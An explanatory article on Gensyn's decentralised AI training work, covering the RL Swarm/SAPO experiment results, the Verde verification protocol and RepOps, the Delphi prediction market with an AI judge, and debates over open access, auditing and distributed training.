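The main experiment used eight copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each copy had its own GPU and trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzle, such as simplifying fractions and working out dates. A correct answer usually scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Every model trained on answers to eight problems per round, and the researchers varied how many of those problems had answers from other models.

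| Own problems | Other models' problems | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

When six of the eight problems came from elsewhere, the models learned quickly but then forgot much of what they had learned. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from weaker models' answers, and that the models together were adding too few good answers to the shared pool.

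The gain of about 94% is in total reward over the whole run, so it does not mean that the final models were nearly twice as accurate. The sharing models also had an advantage in what they trained on. When all eight answers to a problem get the same score, a model learns nothing from them. The sharing models discarded such sets before choosing from the pool, whereas the models training alone had to use everything they wrote. Some of the gain may therefore come from better practice material, which a lone model could also get by writing spare answers and discarding the useless ones. However, each model in the half-and-half setting did better than a lone model while writing only half as many answers.

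Thousands of volunteers then ran the method on their own machines. After about 175 rounds, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models did better in the swarm than alone. Qwen3, a stronger model of similar size, did about equally well either way. The volunteers' software picked shared answers at random without discarding the useless ones, and Amico and colleagues think better selection might help stronger models too. This mixed result is more informative than the 94% figure because Gensyn wants to link up strangers' computers.

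### Is it a descendant of his doctoral work?

Wilser calls RL Swarm "a descendant of Fielding's PhD work", and the two do resemble each other. In the particle swarm optimisation of his doctorate, each candidate moved partly towards its own best result and partly towards the group's. In SAPO, each model learns partly from its own answers and partly from the group's, and relying too heavily on the group's answers causes problems.

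The two methods have little in common, though. Fielding's doctoral system chose a structure for a network, and its candidates shared one table of parameters. SAPO doesn't change the networks' structures, and its participants keep separate models and share text instead of parameters. Amico and colleagues cite neither Fielding's doctoral papers nor any research on particle swarms. RL Swarm seems to reflect his interest in groups that learn together but to use little of his doctoral method.

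### How Verde settles a dispute

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) proposes a way to check work done on strangers' computers. Fielding and Joseph Bonneau are among its nine authors. Bonneau is affiliated with both New York University and the research arm of a16z crypto, Gensyn's lead investor.

The customer gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results match, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong, and the method is cheap enough that the customer can be the referee. For a training run of 8,000 steps, it could go like this:

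1. Each provider saves a copy of the model every 400 steps and sends the referee a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data gives a different code. The referee finds the first copy on which the hashes differ.
2. Both providers re-run the 400 steps before that copy, this time saving every 20 steps, and the referee compares the hashes again.
3. They re-run the 20 steps before the new mismatch and save after each one. This identifies the first step on which they disagree.
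4. Each provider lists every operation in that step, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation that differs. If the providers claim different outputs from the same inputs, the referee does that one calculation and sees who is right.

The providers re-run about 420 steps, or 5% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee's calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

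The customer gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong answer, the customer accepts it because there is no dispute. Security therefore depends partly on choosing providers who are unlikely to collude, and the paper leaves open how a network would do that.

The method also fails if two honest machines can get different results, and normally they can. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With rounding to three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Different GPUs split long sums among their many processors in different ways. Gensyn's RepOps library makes every machine add the numbers in the same order, but each machine can still work on independent sums at the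 same time.

RepOps made training a model with a billion parameters take 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. With two providers, the total work is about 3.3 times that of an ordinary run on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof requires, which is at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

However, it could easily use up the 80% saving on Amazon's prices that Gensyn once projected. If every job ran twice, the A100's overhead would shrink that saving to about a third, and the T4's would raise the cost to nearly twice Amazon's price. Checking only a sample of jobs would cost less.

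In May 2026, Fielding and nine colleagues won the *Best Poster Award* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, for a poster on Gensyn's verification work.

The 2025 version of RepOps handled only programs that ran on a single GPU. By September 2026, Gensyn had extended it enough to train a complete language model, described in *OPEN-1B* (2026). The company published the training data, a copy of the model from every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. Anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result. The main calculations ran several times slower than in standard software. An auditor also has to rely on RepOps, which is proprietary, and this is a little at odds with Gensyn's description of Open-1B as "the first model you don't have to trust".

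### How Delphi settles bets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a particular outcome occurs, so the price works as an estimate of how likely that outcome is. On Delphi, an AI model decides which outcome occurred.

Delphi began on Gensyn's testnet in December 2025 as a way to bet on which open-source AI model would win a set of tests. In Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, Fielding invited people to "trade real technical progress rather than marketing hype and AGI promises". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Users traded with an automated pool, which set prices by a formula known as the logarithmic market scoring rule:

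price of outcome i = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

Here qᵢ is the number of shares people hold in outcome i, and b controls how slowly prices move. Suppose there are two outcomes, b is 100, and nobody has bought anything. Both prices are 0.50. Someone who buys 50 shares in the first outcome pays about 28 in total and pushes its price up to 0.62. Because the pool always quotes a price, nobody has to wait for a seller.

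The real-money version opened on 22 April 2026 and takes markets on other subjects. Gensyn's mainnet opened the same day, although Fielding had told The Block to expect it "in the coming weeks". The AI judge can run in the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), a Gensyn tool that makes a model give exactly the same output on any supported machine. REE produces a receipt that records the model, prompt, settings and answer. FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* explains that users can rerun the judge to check the verdict.

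This protects traders against an operator who swaps the verdict, but not against a wrong verdict, because a model that misreads the question will misread it the same way on every machine. If the judge has to look something up with an outside tool, the results are reproducible only if the application saves them and feeds them back in, according to Gensyn's documentation. So the claim in the AAP press release that AI judges remove "the risk of human manipulation or bias" goes too far. Research that Gensyn published in July 2026 combines AI verdicts with a voting process for disputes, which suggests that the company does not expect the AI's verdict always to be final.

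People who create markets earn trading fees, which Gensyn says are paid automatically in USDC, a digital coin pegged to the dollar. The protocol takes another 0.5% of all trading. Fielding told The Block that the protocol would use this fee to buy Gensyn tokens and destroy some of them. The fee seems to conflict with the press release's promise of no "platform gatekeepers taking a cut". The launch post also said that anyone could create a market, but at first only invited people could. Fielding said the invite list would grow until the platform was fully open.

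### What people can use now

The first application on Gensyn's live network was therefore a prediction market. Gensyn's *Verde* described the original plan as "a global free market over ML compute". In late November 2026, the front page of Gensyn's documentation listed three tools: REE; trading software for Delphi; and AXL, which lets AI programs on different machines send messages directly to each other. None of them lets a customer pay strangers to train a model. Gensyn has archived RL Swarm with other products it no longer actively maintains, and it is not running any official swarms.

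Fielding had called RL Swarm "a somewhat hacky demo" in 2025, so its retirement is not very surprising. He told Wilser that the real product was the underlying infrastructure for running models consistently, connecting machines and verifying their work. REE and AXL are recognisably parts of that infrastructure. He also said that payments would come later, but Gensyn has not introduced them for training.

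In December 2025, the AAP press release for Gensyn's token sale listed the company's own counts of more than 2 million models trained, 165,000 users and 90 million transactions on the testnet. Each participant in RL Swarm trained a copy of a small existing model, so most of the 2 million models are probably such copies. Some users may have joined in the hope of token rewards. Gensyn also reported "millions" in trading volume for Delphi's trial, but that version used test tokens, so the figure is not evidence that people would bet real money.

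Neither the launch coverage nor Gensyn's research includes an independent count of active machines on RL Swarm or a count of real-money trades on Delphi. These counts would be the best outside evidence on each.

### Fielding's public profile

Fielding mostly makes his case in podcasts, at conferences and in the cryptocurrency press. He spoke at CoinDesk's Consensus 2025 conference in Toronto, and CoinDesk published Wilser's interview with him as a preview. Wilser had already talked to him "on panel after panel" and hosts The People's AI, which Gensyn has sponsored. The interview is useful for Fielding's views, but Wilser asks friendly questions, and several obvious objections never come up.

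### A right to build AI

"People should have the right to build machine learning technologies," Fielding told Wilser. He wants anyone to be able to get the necessary resources instantly, through software, without asking a large company. He compared the goal to open source, where anybody can use and change a program.

The most serious objection is that some people will build dangerous things. A company that trains a powerful model in its own data centre can stop, and a government can order it to. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a conference report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic decided early that year not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because of concerns about it. The founders wanted a network that anyone can join and nobody can turn off, and no one can make that decision on such a network.

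Wilser did not raise the problem in the interview, and Fielding did not address it. It is mostly hypothetical for now, since RL Swarm worked with very small models and Gensyn does not sell training. But the danger grows with the network's success, so Gensyn would need an answer before it could train a frontier model. It could refuse some jobs, but the network would then lose the open access that Fielding wants.

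### Would more builders make AI safer?

Wider access could also reduce bias and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). If one or two companies train all the leading models, everyone gets the same blind spots. More builders would make more varied mistakes, and more people could spot them. Gensyn makes the political side of this argument in its essay *GPT@home*, asking whether people are comfortable with so few companies in control.

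One weakness is that many builders start from the same few models. Amico and colleagues reported volunteer results for two models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and a thousand people who fine-tune Qwen may well all keep its biases. Variety also helps little against the worst risks. If one badly aligned model can do great harm, a hundred well-aligned ones don't cancel it out, and having more builders makes it more likely that somebody will build a harmful one.

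Gensyn's own safety argument is about auditing, and on its news page it calls auditable training "the best defense against the future of AI we're being warned about". The idea has some support among safety researchers. At the FAR.AI workshop, more than 100 people discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including by re-running computations. An audit like Open-1B's is valuable because it could reveal that a developer had secretly added training data or tampered with the model. But a model trained exactly as its published recipe describes can still be biased or dangerous. The audit also needs the developer's co-operation, and the developers most worth checking are the least likely to give it.

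### Will training outgrow the data centre?

Gensyn expects today's large models to give way to "sharded parameters existing over every device in the world". Its argument is mainly about cost. The company has put the price of a single training run as high as $100 billion, which very few firms could pay. Fielding told Wilser that scarce resources give the big AI companies a "huge moat" that "doesn't need to exist".

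Training can be expensive without having stopped scaling, however, and companies with large data centres still produce the strongest models. Home computers are also limited by slow upload speeds, which adding more machines does not fix. In ordinary shared training, each machine regularly sends out an update for every parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 144 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take 16 hours to send one update, while GPUs in the same data centre can do it in seconds or less. Researchers can reduce this difference by compressing the updates and sending them less often, but it is very large.

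Distributed training has progressed to larger models. In July 2024, Import AI (2024), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on servers in different countries. Clark warned that this showed only that small models could be trained this way. By 2026, *ImportAI 449* was reporting a distributed run for a model with 72 billion parameters, which considerably weakens the 2024 objection. But distributed training need not involve home computers. The 2024 project used A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, which are data-centre hardware.

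Fielding's best reply is probably RL Swarm itself. Its computers exchange written answers, which even a slow connection can send in moments, and any participant can drop out without stopping the rest. However, every participant needs a machine that can hold and train a whole model, so a swarm of a thousand laptops produces a thousand models, each small enough to train on a laptop. Fielding told Wilser that someone could combine them into a "final meta-model", but Amico and colleagues did not test that.
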